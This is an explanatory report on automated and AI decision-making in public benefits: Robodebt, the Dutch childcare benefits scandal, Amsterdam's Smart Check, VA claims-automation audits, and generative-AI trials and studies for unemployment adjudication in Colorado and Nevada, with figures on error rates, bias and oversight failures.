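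By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it continued for another three years. In November 2019, when a Victoria Legal Aid test case was before the courts and a class action had just been filed, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in a statement by Australia's Prime Minister.

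The inquiry also led to more compensation. A 2021 settlement had provided about A$112 million, but the Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed payments.

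### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrected the amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, to select applications for review. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but did not see why a score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

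The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the debts were large because of how the authority applied the law. If a parent could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of their own payments might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it in October 2019.

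Officials made matters worse by punishing parents as a group. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to large groups of their clients without first establishing that each parent had done something wrong. In the best-known case, in 2014, about 300 families lost their benefits because officials suspected the agency they all used. The risk model had not selected these families. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

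A fairer model would have selected different parents for review, but any of them with a gap in their paperwork would still have faced a demand for full repayment. A more proportionate law would have ruined fewer families, but the selection would still have been discriminatory.

As in Australia, a government lawyer objected: in March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards the families in the 2014 case and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same families that August. The affair became a national scandal mainly because of journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, the parents' lawyer, and two members of parliament who kept asking for documents. Some parents who requested their own files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

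In December 2020, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month. The state has since offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, many of whom were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

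### How far was AI to blame?

When the Michigan settlement was approved, the claimants' lawyer Michael Pitt attributed the harm to "the use of algorithms instead of people to adjudicate unemployment claims" (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). He was right that the agency had replaced people, but people following the same instructions also made many errors. Michigan's investigators relied on averaged wages, and the Dutch anti-fraud team cut off hundreds of families without using a model. In Michigan and Australia, the central calculation was simple division, which people could do by hand.

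Automation made the harm much larger. An official who has to ask an employer for weekly wages can raise only a limited number of debts a day, and sometimes the employer's answer will show that there is no debt. Software removed both the limit and the chance to discover the mistake. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. This is a strong argument against automating accusations end to end, whether the software uses a language model or simple arithmetic.

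Budget pressure and harsh penalties also contributed. Australia's government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, so admitting that averaging was unlawful would have created a budget shortfall. Michigan's penalty and the Dutch recovery rule turned small discrepancies into debts that people could not pay. Legislators and officials chose these policies, and the same software would have done much less damage under milder ones.

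In all three places, a lawyer working for the government had raised a central objection, and in Australia this happened before the scheme started. Undetected errors therefore also do not explain why these failures persisted. A better error-detection tool would mostly have produced findings that officials had already heard, though it might have helped by measuring how common the errors were. Officials can more easily set aside a warning that averaging may be unlawful than a random sample in which most of the debts are false. None of the three agencies published such a sample while its system was running.

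The people accused were in a weaker position than the lawyers because they often couldn't see the evidence against them. A claimant who didn't know that the agency had averaged their wages, for example, had little reason to send it a weekly breakdown. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in several fields, including government benefits. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained some evidence about how the system worked, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it does not establish that access to evidence causes people to win.

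### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam later tried to build a fraud model, called Smart Check, that avoided these mistakes. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* described the project in a joint investigation in June 2025. The model was meant to help decide which welfare applications caseworkers should investigate, and it could not reject an application. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out nationality and gender.

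The city chose a type of model, called an explainable boosting machine, whose scores staff can take apart. In its basic form, it adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{15}$ are the applicant's characteristics, and the model learns the constant $\beta_0$ and each function $f$ from past cases. A caseworker can therefore see how much each characteristic added to a score, which Dutch tax officials could not do.

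The model was explainable but still unfair. The developers found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with it, and men more often than women. Leaving out nationality had not prevented the first disparity, because other characteristics can be related to nationality. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training, which greatly reduced the disparities in their tests.

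In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on real applications for three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. A plausible reason is that the new applicants differed from the people in past investigations, so a correction that suited the old data did not suit them. Welfare recipients on the city's advisory council had opposed the project from the start because they did not think the city should use an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help.

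In the pilot, Smart Check also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, and it was no better at identifying the ones who needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

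## What happened when the US automated parts of veterans' claims?

VA has mostly used automation to pay people faster, whereas Michigan and Amsterdam used it to look for fraud. VA's Automated Decision Support system gathers evidence on veterans' disability claims for an employee, who makes the decision. A separate rule-based system can grant benefits to the families of dead veterans with no person involved. VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) published audits of an early version of the evidence tool in 2023 and of the survivors' system in 2026.

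### How Automated Decision Support works

The tool targets the slowest part of a claim. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, that about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending was spent gathering evidence, making sense of it and giving the veteran a decision. Making the decision itself is one of the quickest steps. In July 2026, 80 percent of VA's 600,000 pending claims were still in evidence gathering, according to FedScoop.

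VA first piloted the tool in 2021, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce*. The pilot started with veterans who already received compensation for high blood pressure and wanted a higher rating. VA rates each disability from 0 to 100 percent in 10-point steps, and the rating determines the monthly payment. Officials chose blood pressure because the criteria are objective.

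For each claim, the software searched VA treatment records for blood pressure readings and prescriptions, compiled them into a summary sheet, and added it to the veteran's electronic file. The claims processor read the sheet, looked for evidence the software had missed, and decided whether the file was sufficient or the veteran needed a medical examination. If it was sufficient, the processor worked out the veteran's "predominant" blood pressure, meaning the most common or prevailing level, and assigned the matching rating.

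A note on the sheet warned that the system did not check every source and that the processor still had to review all the evidence. VA still relies on this review as a safeguard. Sandra Flint, a senior VA benefits official, told lawmakers that when data appear to be missing from the tool, the decision-maker can find them (Government Executive, 2026). But the processor first has to notice the gap, and people often check a machine's output too little, a tendency called automation bias.

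### The 2023 audit of blood pressure claims

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) is the part of VA that decides veterans' claims. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined the summary sheets and decisions for 30 of the 97 claims that the project completed from December 2021 to May 2022, and for 30 of the 86 completed from June to September 2022.

They found 37 percent of the sheets in the first batch deficient and 57 percent in the second. Some sheets left out blood pressure readings or medications, and others contained wrong readings. Some lacked context, such as whether a reading came from an emergency room visit, when blood pressure may be unusually high. The software failed to recognise duplicates, picked up false evidence, and did not search all of VA's health record systems.

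A few missing readings can change a rating. Suppose a veteran has ten readings, six high enough for a higher rating and four too low. If the software misses three of the high ones, the sheet will show three high readings and four low ones, and the veteran will seem to qualify only for the lower rating. A processor can find the missing readings only by searching the records again. The auditors concluded that the sheets did not reduce the burden of reviewing the evidence by hand.

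Sixteen of the 60 claims, or 27 percent, had inaccurate decisions. The auditors traced these mainly to the project's own guidance rather than to the faulty sheets. The guidance differed from VA's manual on how to determine the predominant blood pressure and how to judge whether a claim could be decided without an examination. Processors who followed it repeated its mistakes, much as software repeats a mistaken rule. The two batches fit this explanation, since each contained eight wrong decisions even though the second had more deficient sheets, but batches of 30 are too small to settle the matter.

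The audit covered only claims from the project. It has no error rate for similar claims that VA processed in the ordinary way, so it can't show whether the tool made decisions better or worse.

VA's own checks had missed the problems. Its local quality reviewers examined 167 of the project's 183 claims, and VA reported 100 percent accuracy for sheets that the auditors had found deficient. The project's leaders did not question this result, although their own documents had recorded problems with the sheets since January 2022. A contractor that VA later hired to do the checking found deficiencies on every sheet it examined. One project leader acknowledged that the local reviewers may have been the wrong people for the job because they were not experts in automation.

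VA's regular quality review had checked only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. That is weak evidence that the decisions were accurate, because even if 27 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of three will contain no errors about 39 percent of the time ($0.73^3 \approx 0.39$). The chief of quality sampling also told the auditors that the regular review was not designed to measure quality for individual disabilities.

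VA could not say how much time the tool saved either. A technology official told the auditors that any improvement might have come from giving the project's claims priority, an advantage that would disappear once most claims went through the tool. VA agreed fully with two of the four recommendations and partly or in principle with the others, and asked the auditors to close all four. The auditors kept them open but acknowledged that the office they had examined was still new. By January 2023 VA had already extended the automation to 56 more diagnostic codes and to eight regional offices.

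### Software that grants survivors' claims

Dependency and Indemnity Compensation is a monthly payment to the spouse, children or parents of someone who died in the line of duty or from an injury or illness connected to military service. VA's system for survivors' claims extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, then applies rules written in advance. If the claim meets all the rules, the system grants it, authorises the payment and writes the notification letter. Otherwise, it sends the claim to an employee.

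This is end-to-end automation, but it is much less dangerous than Michigan's because the software can only grant claims. If a family's claim fails a rule, a person decides it. The software can still pay the wrong person or pay too little. In May 2025, VA announced that it was expanding the automation to reduce "red tape" for grieving families. According to Task & Purpose, Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans supports this kind of rules-based automation for its speed, but wants human oversight strong enough to spot errors.

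VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered an estimated 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 through August 2024. The auditors drew a random sample of 160. They took half the sample from cases where high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, because early testing had suggested that those cases carried a higher risk of error.

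| Deficiency | Decisions in the sample of 160 | Projection for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not properly list the evidence | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| No full written explanation, as VA's manual then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter did not state the findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal summary listed information in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
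| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 |

### How nearly every decision could be defective and most grants justified

The same audit found that nearly all the automated decisions had a legal or procedural deficiency. Nearly all of these deficiencies were procedural errors in how the system explained the decision, and in most cases the available evidence supported granting the benefit. At least 2 percent of the automated decisions had outcome errors that led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million.

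In most of the claims with defective decisions, an eligible family received the benefit along with an inadequate letter. Some news coverage did not distinguish between a defective decision and a wrongly decided claim. Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) treats the defective decisions as ruined claims.

Some of the deficiencies were minor, such as internal summaries with entries in the wrong order. VA staff told the auditors that human claims processors also often skipped the full written explanation, and in March 2025 VA removed the requirement to write one from its manual, for human decisions as well as automated ones. The audit did not sample human decisions, so it doesn't show that the software explained its decisions worse than employees did.

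A more serious omission concerned findings in the claimant's favour, such as that the veteran's death was connected to military service. Federal law requires VA to tell claimants about these findings, which bind later decision-makers unless there was a clear and unmistakable error. A survivor who later disputes the benefit's start date could use such a finding to avoid proving the same fact again. The automated letters had a section for findings, but it typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria.

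The 2 percent figure is a cautious minimum. The auditors' best estimate was 418 wrong payments, or about 5 percent of the grants, worth $6.7 million. Because the sample contained only nine such errors and the 90 percent confidence interval was wide (124 to 713), they reported the lower limit of a one-sided interval, 189 decisions. The system sometimes granted benefits for a death unrelated to service or without verifying that the claimant was eligible, and it sometimes omitted an extra payment for survivors who needed a caregiver.

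VA objected to the sampling and asked how the auditors had concluded that blood pressure cases were more prone to error. The auditors replied that they had reached no such conclusion, and had sampled more of these cases only to test an early suspicion. To correct for the oversampling, they gave each case a weight equal to the number of decisions it represented:

$$\text{estimated errors} = w_h e_h + w_o e_o$$

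Here $e_h$ and $e_o$ are the errors found among the 80 blood pressure cases and the 80 other cases, and $w_h$ and $w_o$ are their weights, roughly 13 and 90. About five of the nine errors must have been in blood pressure cases and four in the others, since $13 \times 5 + 90 \times 4 = 425$, which is close to the published 418. Because the two groups are the same size, this split gives little sign that blood pressure cases go wrong more often.

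### Why the defects lasted

None of the 160 sampled decisions from the survivors' system listed the evidence properly. Most listed only the death certificate and omitted, for example, the evidence that the claimant was the veteran's surviving spouse. The system left out the same information every time because its rules were written that way, whereas an employee who forgets to list a document may remember it in the next case.

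This meant that anyone who compared a single decision with the legal requirements could have seen the defect. A VA analyst reported it in April 2020, but staff closed the report that month and changed nothing, because they thought it was enough to list the application in the letter and the death certificate in the decision. The auditors found similar errors in 20 further decisions from September and October 2025.

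The wrong payments were harder to detect because they arose only in some cases. A rule that fails to verify a claimant's eligibility, for instance, causes a wrong payment only when the claimant is ineligible. Reviewers have to read many cases or test unusual ones to find such faults.

VA's checklist for automated decisions missed the universal defect because it mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. The checklist for human decisions also covered the summary of the evidence and other legal and procedural requirements. A system can pass the automation checklist while following a rule that breaks the law. VA also reviewed decisions after software updates and when it spotted trends, but neither kind of review led to a recommendation for improving the automation during the year the auditors studied.

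VA argued that the two checklists should never be identical, because the one for human decisions is designed to catch variation between people, and rule-based software doesn't vary in that way. This is a reasonable argument for checking fewer cases, since reviewers don't need to check a template hundreds of times if every letter uses it. But someone still has to compare the template with the law at least once, and again whenever either changes. The auditors agreed that the checklists could differ, as long as VA's reviews could identify decisions that broke the rules.

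VA also said that its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and lets VA state them in either the decision or the letter. This doesn't answer the auditors' complaint that the letters usually referred to a generic attachment instead of stating the findings. VA's own staff had agreed with that complaint in May 2025. VA still promised to update the letters after moving to a new platform, with a target date of October 31, 2026.

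### What VA told Congress

In 2022, Congress passed the PACT Act, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. The law also required VA to submit a plan for modernising its benefits technology and to describe how it would incorporate several principles. These included that automation "should not be end-to-end", that claims processors should continue to make the decisions to grant benefits, and that automation should not weaken VA's duty to notify claimants.

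VA was already using software to grant some survivors' benefits with no person involved. It began in 2014 with one category of claims, and in late 2019 it started automating the category that the auditors examined. VA submitted its plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024, but neither document disclosed that VA granted some of these claims this way. The auditors warned that Congress might not fully understand how the system worked.

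VA's defence relies on an opinion from its own lawyers, dated a week before the act became law. They noted that the act uses "should" rather than "must", and concluded that it did not prevent VA from paying certain survivors' benefits automatically. In their reading, the act required VA only to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles. That may well be right, but it doesn't excuse VA, because the auditors found that the plan and supplement did not describe how VA applied the principles to these claims.

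The auditors closed two of their three recommendations on July 8, 2026, according to the page that tracks VA OIG's review. One asked VA to revise the checklist, and the other asked it to consult its lawyers about the plan and take corrective action if needed. Closing the second does not establish that the original plan complied with the law. The third recommendation, to fix the automated decisions and letters, was still open in August.

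### Is VA faster at the cost of accuracy?

VA's strongest evidence for its wider modernisation is that it now decides claims faster. By its own figures, the average disability claim takes about 81 days, down from 141, and its decisions are about 94 percent accurate. The War Horse reports that the backlog of claims pending for more than 125 days has fallen by more than 70 percent since the beginning of 2025. According to U.S. Medicine, Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that trained employees decide every disability claim and that the software only supports them. His testimony is compatible with the audit of the survivors' system, because survivors' claims are for a separate benefit.

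People inside VA credited the faster decisions not only to automation but also to hiring under previous administrations and heavy use of overtime, according to The War Horse. If Shute's 86 percent applied to the old average, gathering evidence, weighing it and giving the decision took about 121 of the 141 days. Cutting that time in half would account for the whole improvement. Either better software or more employees working longer hours could have done this.

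The accuracy figure has the same limits as any internal quality review. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, such review produced high scores without measurably improving decisions. The figure also averages over many kinds of claims, so a fault that affects one condition could barely change it. If the figure applies to whole claims, 94 percent accuracy means errors in about 186,000 of the 3.1 million claims that VA processed in fiscal 2026.

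Many VA employees and veterans' advocates view the automation less favourably. Employees say that an automated tool designed to speed up claims makes mistakes that can lead to errors, delays and denials, according to an investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*). Representative Nikki Budzinski had already said that some employees reported incorrect information from the claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Government Executive reported that Representative Maxine Dexter had heard from the officers who help veterans in her district that decisions were faster but that "their impression is that errors are increasing".

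These accounts are good evidence that the tools make mistakes that employees notice, but much weaker evidence of how often those mistakes change a decision. A rise in errors as VA uses more automation could come from the tools, but the pressure on employees has changed too. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes mandatory overtime and pressure to produce more decisions. It also reports a higher quota, but for attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, who handle appeals rather than initial claims.

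Paul Rushing, a veteran in Katz's article, received a denial letter that cited a doctor's opinion on a question the doctor had never evaluated and that mentioned medical issues unrelated to his claim. Rushing concluded that someone had copied text from another veteran's letter. A hurried employee could make this mistake without using AI.

Katz also reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews, in which veterans ask VA to look at a decision again, has doubled since January 2025. VA may be making more errors, but a record number of decisions will produce more requests for review even at a constant error rate. The number pending will also grow if VA takes longer to complete each review.

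The July 2026 testimony by Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, doesn't settle the question either, because it drew on earlier work by GAO and the inspector general and presented no new measurement of the tools' accuracy. VA expects generative AI to take on more of the work on disability claims, including "preliminary adjudication", and Thomas warned that the opacity of such systems could make errors harder for VA to detect. In the survivors' system, auditors could read the written rules and see why every decision had the same defect. A language model has no such rules to inspect, so auditors would depend much more on testing its output.

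VA could isolate the effect of Automated Decision Support by withholding the summary from a random share of claims and comparing decisions on those claims with decisions on the rest. Neither audit made this comparison, and a national accuracy rate can't isolate the tool's effect.

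## Does generative AI improve the work of benefits adjudicators?

Magesh and colleagues tested a generative AI tool for unemployment claims in Colorado and, unlike VA's auditors, had a comparison group. The adjudicators liked the tool, but on average it neither saved them time nor improved their work. Other states have moved ahead without a trial of this kind. Nevada has paid for software that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, and Michigan uses AI to look for errors in food benefit cases. Neither system appears to have a published evaluation.

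### The Colorado tool

Magesh and colleagues built the tool for fact-finding because adjudicators found this stage slow and tedious, and new staff found it hard to learn. They also hoped that better questions would mean fewer rounds of correspondence.

One language model suggests topics. The adjudicator picks from them or types an instruction, for example to ask about an incident with a manager on a particular date. A second model then drafts the questions.

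Both are versions of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024 and that anyone can run on their own computers. The researchers fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of the task. They could not use larger commercial models because the state required all claimant data to stay on its own secure system.

To train the second model, the researchers needed instructions paired with the questions they should produce. The state had plenty of old questions but no instructions, so the researchers showed real questions to larger models and asked for an instruction that could have produced them. They used only claims from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, and had a larger model clean up hastily written questions. This gave them 46,000 training examples.

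### How the trial worked

Eight adjudicators wrote questionnaires for a sample of 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. They each handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and the researchers chose at random which came first. This crossover design let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool. Splitting only eight people into two groups could have been misleading, because one unusually good adjudicator could have made either group look better.

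Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. No adjudicator received a claim they had originally handled. The trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish.

Six reviewers from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They marked on a five-point scale which one would be better to send. Their 1,598 comparisons also included the questionnaires the agency had originally sent and some the model had written without human editing.

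### No faster and, on average, no better

Adjudicators finished a questionnaire only 4 seconds sooner with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). The tool seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick, such as those that needed no questions. On complicated claims, adjudicators spent the time they had saved editing the draft to focus it on the important details.

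The questionnaires became slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. Adjudicators followed up on 87 percent of claims both with and without the tool, although the researchers had worried that easy drafting would tempt them to question people unnecessarily.

| Questionnaires compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool vs unaided adjudicator | 750 | No clear difference (p = 0.37) |
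| Model alone vs historical | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Unaided adjudicator vs historical | 105 | Unaided 56%, historical 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with tool vs model alone | 202 | Strongly favoured the adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |

The reviewers also preferred the unaided adjudicators' work to the model's. The model's drafts were probably somewhat worse than what these adjudicators would have written themselves. Editing probably improved the drafts, but only to the standard the adjudicators would have reached without them.

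Adjudicators used 22 percent of the model's drafts unchanged and almost completely rewrote only 1 percent. Magesh and colleagues take this, along with the improvement from editing, as a sign that adjudicators neither trusted the tool blindly nor ignored it. Nobody planted errors in the drafts to see whether adjudicators would catch them, which would have given stronger evidence.

### Three ways to judge the same tool

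Colorado would probably have adopted the tool if it had relied only on users' opinions. All eight adjudicators called it very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only four thought it saved them time. People can like a tool because it makes a tedious task more pleasant, even if it doesn't make them faster.

A comparison with old files would also have favoured the tool, since reviewers preferred the model's drafts to the historical questionnaires by 54 to 31 percent. Magesh and colleagues write that the system "significantly outperformed" the historical baseline, but that claim is too strong for a result based on 90 comparisons, with a p-value of 0.1.

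AI showed no average benefit over unaided adjudicators in the same trial. The unaided adjudicators' questionnaires also beat those in the old files by 56 to 26 percent, a slightly wider margin than the model's. So something other than AI made questionnaires better in the trial than in ordinary work.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The participants may have been more skilled than the typical adjudicator, since the agency picked them partly based on their interest and their managers' recommendations. The conditions were also easier, with no backlog and an interface that showed the relevant information in one place. Finally, people may take more care when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

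The trial can't separate these explanations. If the easier conditions made the difference, Colorado could improve its questionnaires without a language model, through a better interface or smaller caseloads. If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool might still help their less skilled colleagues. Magesh and colleagues expect that it would improve quality in practice, especially when a surge in claims forces agencies to hire many inexperienced people, but the trial did not include new staff or a backlog. They argue that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, but the reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators, which counts against that claim.

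### The two adjudicators who improved

Two of the adjudicators reported that the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and the reviewers strongly preferred the work they did with it (96 comparisons, p < 0.001). Their questionnaires were clearly worse than their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but this gap disappeared when they used it.

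This is the most promising result for the tool, because a claimant's chances shouldn't depend on which adjudicator opens the file. But 96 comparisons of two people's work are weak evidence about anyone else, even if they are good evidence about those two. The researchers also formed the group based on a survey that people completed after using the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools may help less experienced staff, but they used the survey to sort people by how much the tool had helped them, not by experience.

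The trial also did not have claimants or employers answer the questionnaire, so it provides no evidence on whether the tool would have led to fewer rounds of correspondence or more accurate decisions. With so few adjudicators, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one would probably write better drafts. But adjudicators would still have to check those drafts against the file, so it would take another trial to find out whether better drafts save time.

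### Ruling without enough facts

Before writing any questions, an adjudicator has to notice that the file is incomplete. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even models much newer than Colorado's are bad at this. It calls the tendency to answer confidently when necessary facts are missing "factual presumptuousness." A model can describe the law and the file correctly, without inventing anything, and still have no basis for a ruling.

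Let $R$ be the set of legal requirements for a decision and $F$ the facts in the file. The gap is

$$G = \{\, r \in R : F \text{ does not adequately support } r \,\}.$$

A system should rule only if $G$ is empty. Otherwise it should answer "inconclusive" and list what is missing.

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law, drawing on the training materials the state uses for its adjudicators. They deliberately left one to four critical facts out of 56 percent of the questions. They gave the questions, along with the relevant statutes, regulations and official guidance, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM (a Google tool for answering questions about documents).

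The four systems were right 84 to 90 percent of the time when the facts were complete, but when facts were missing, they detected this in only 15 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM to 30 percent for GPT 5.2. Sonnet 4.5 ruled the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, even though none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The systems generally detected gaps more often when more facts were missing, and GPT 5.2 did so in 70 percent of the cases that lacked four facts.

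The wording of the prompt probably made these results worse. The instructions were to give a "clear determination" in one paragraph, with no mention that the model could decline to decide. A person given those instructions might feel obliged to choose. But a busy adjudicator may well word a question to a chatbot in much the same way.

### A claim with a missing fact

In one example from Afane and colleagues, a worker quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer said the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The new wage was 29 percent lower and $7 below the bottom of the usual local range for the job, $32 to $38 an hour, so an adjudicator might be inclined to grant the claim at once.

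Colorado's rules also require that the cut was unreasonable. The adjudicator must consider the employer's finances, whether the cut applied to everyone in the same class of job or only to the claimant, and whether similar workers accepted it. The claimant must also have objected to the new rate and not accepted it. The file contains nothing about other workers and does not mention an objection, although the claimant's quick departure hints at one.

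The claim is strong if the employer singled out this worker and the worker complained immediately, but it could fail if the whole team accepted the same cut and the worker never objected. The original file is consistent with both, so the adjudicator should ask the worker whether and how they objected, and the employer should explain who else took the cut.

### Listing the gaps before deciding

Afane and colleagues first gave the models more detailed instructions, which told them to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing. This helped, but it made GPT 5.2 too cautious. The model recognised 90 percent of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85 to 68 percent. Sonnet 4.5 did not become too cautious, but it still missed more than half of the incomplete cases.

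Their own method, Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists (SPEC), breaks the task into steps. After the system retrieves the relevant law and guidance, it calls the model three times with different instructions:

1. The first call turns the law and guidance into a checklist of requirements.
2. The second compares each item with the facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed.
3. The third reviews the first two and can overturn their assessments.

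The system issues a ruling only if no critical gap remains. Using Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89 percent of both complete and incomplete cases. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70 percent when the researchers merged the separate review with the second step.

The overall scores depend heavily on how many cases are incomplete. If $q$ is that share, $d$ the accuracy on incomplete cases and $c$ the accuracy on complete ones, then

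$$\text{overall accuracy} = qd + (1-q)c.$$

Afane and colleagues note that Colorado adjudicators sought more information in 87 percent of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would be even greater in practice. The last column of this table shows the formula's results with $q = 0.87$.

| Method | Complete cases | Incomplete cases | Overall in the test | Overall if 87% are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
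| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% | 37% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Always answer "inconclusive" | 0% | 100% | 56% | 87% |

SPEC's lead over the standard prompt grows, but its lead over GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions shrinks from nine points to two. A program that never decided anything would do about as well as GPT 5.2 with those instructions. The two separate accuracy figures are therefore more useful to an agency than the overall score.

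The test was also simpler than real casework. Afane and colleagues made the incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones, whereas real files contain vague statements and facts of disputed relevance. At 89 percent, SPEC would still issue rulings on about 11 of every 100 incomplete claims.

### Nevada's draft appeal rulings

Nevada uses its tool for a more consequential task than Colorado did. A state employee called a referee hears each unemployment appeal and writes the decision. Under the new process, software reads the hearing record and documents, checks the law, and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the state built the tool on Google's Vertex AI platform and that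 it draws on a database of state unemployment law and past appeals.

In May 2025, Nevada officials were already saying that the tool had made the process four times quicker, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). That September, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75 percent and significantly improved consistency. The entry gives no error rate and does not explain how the agency measured consistency.

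Yet in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and its launch was weeks away, so the earlier figures can't describe routine use. Poor accuracy had delayed the $2.6 million project. In some tests the tool cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems.

The time savings are also uncertain. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool takes five minutes to produce a ruling and that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without the tool, a case takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The tool could save a lot of time on long cases but might slow down the simplest ones.

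The contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct in 90 percent of cases, though the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90 percent, the tool would produce 100 wrong drafts in 1,000 appeals. If referees caught 80, they would still sign 20. We would need the referees' error rate without the tool on the same cases to know whether it makes their rulings more or less accurate. State senator Skip Daly worries that referees will become comfortable with the tool and start to rely on it.

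*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, says that the state has rolled out the tool and that claimants cannot opt out. Nevada does not appear to have published its test results or the number of appeals the tool has handled.

### Michigan's food benefit reviews

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) checks food stamp (SNAP) cases for mistakes before staff approve them. It combines AI with written rules, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. It flags discrepancies, and a state employee decides what to do about them. The state told reporters that MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI, the same platform that Nevada uses (States Newsroom, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

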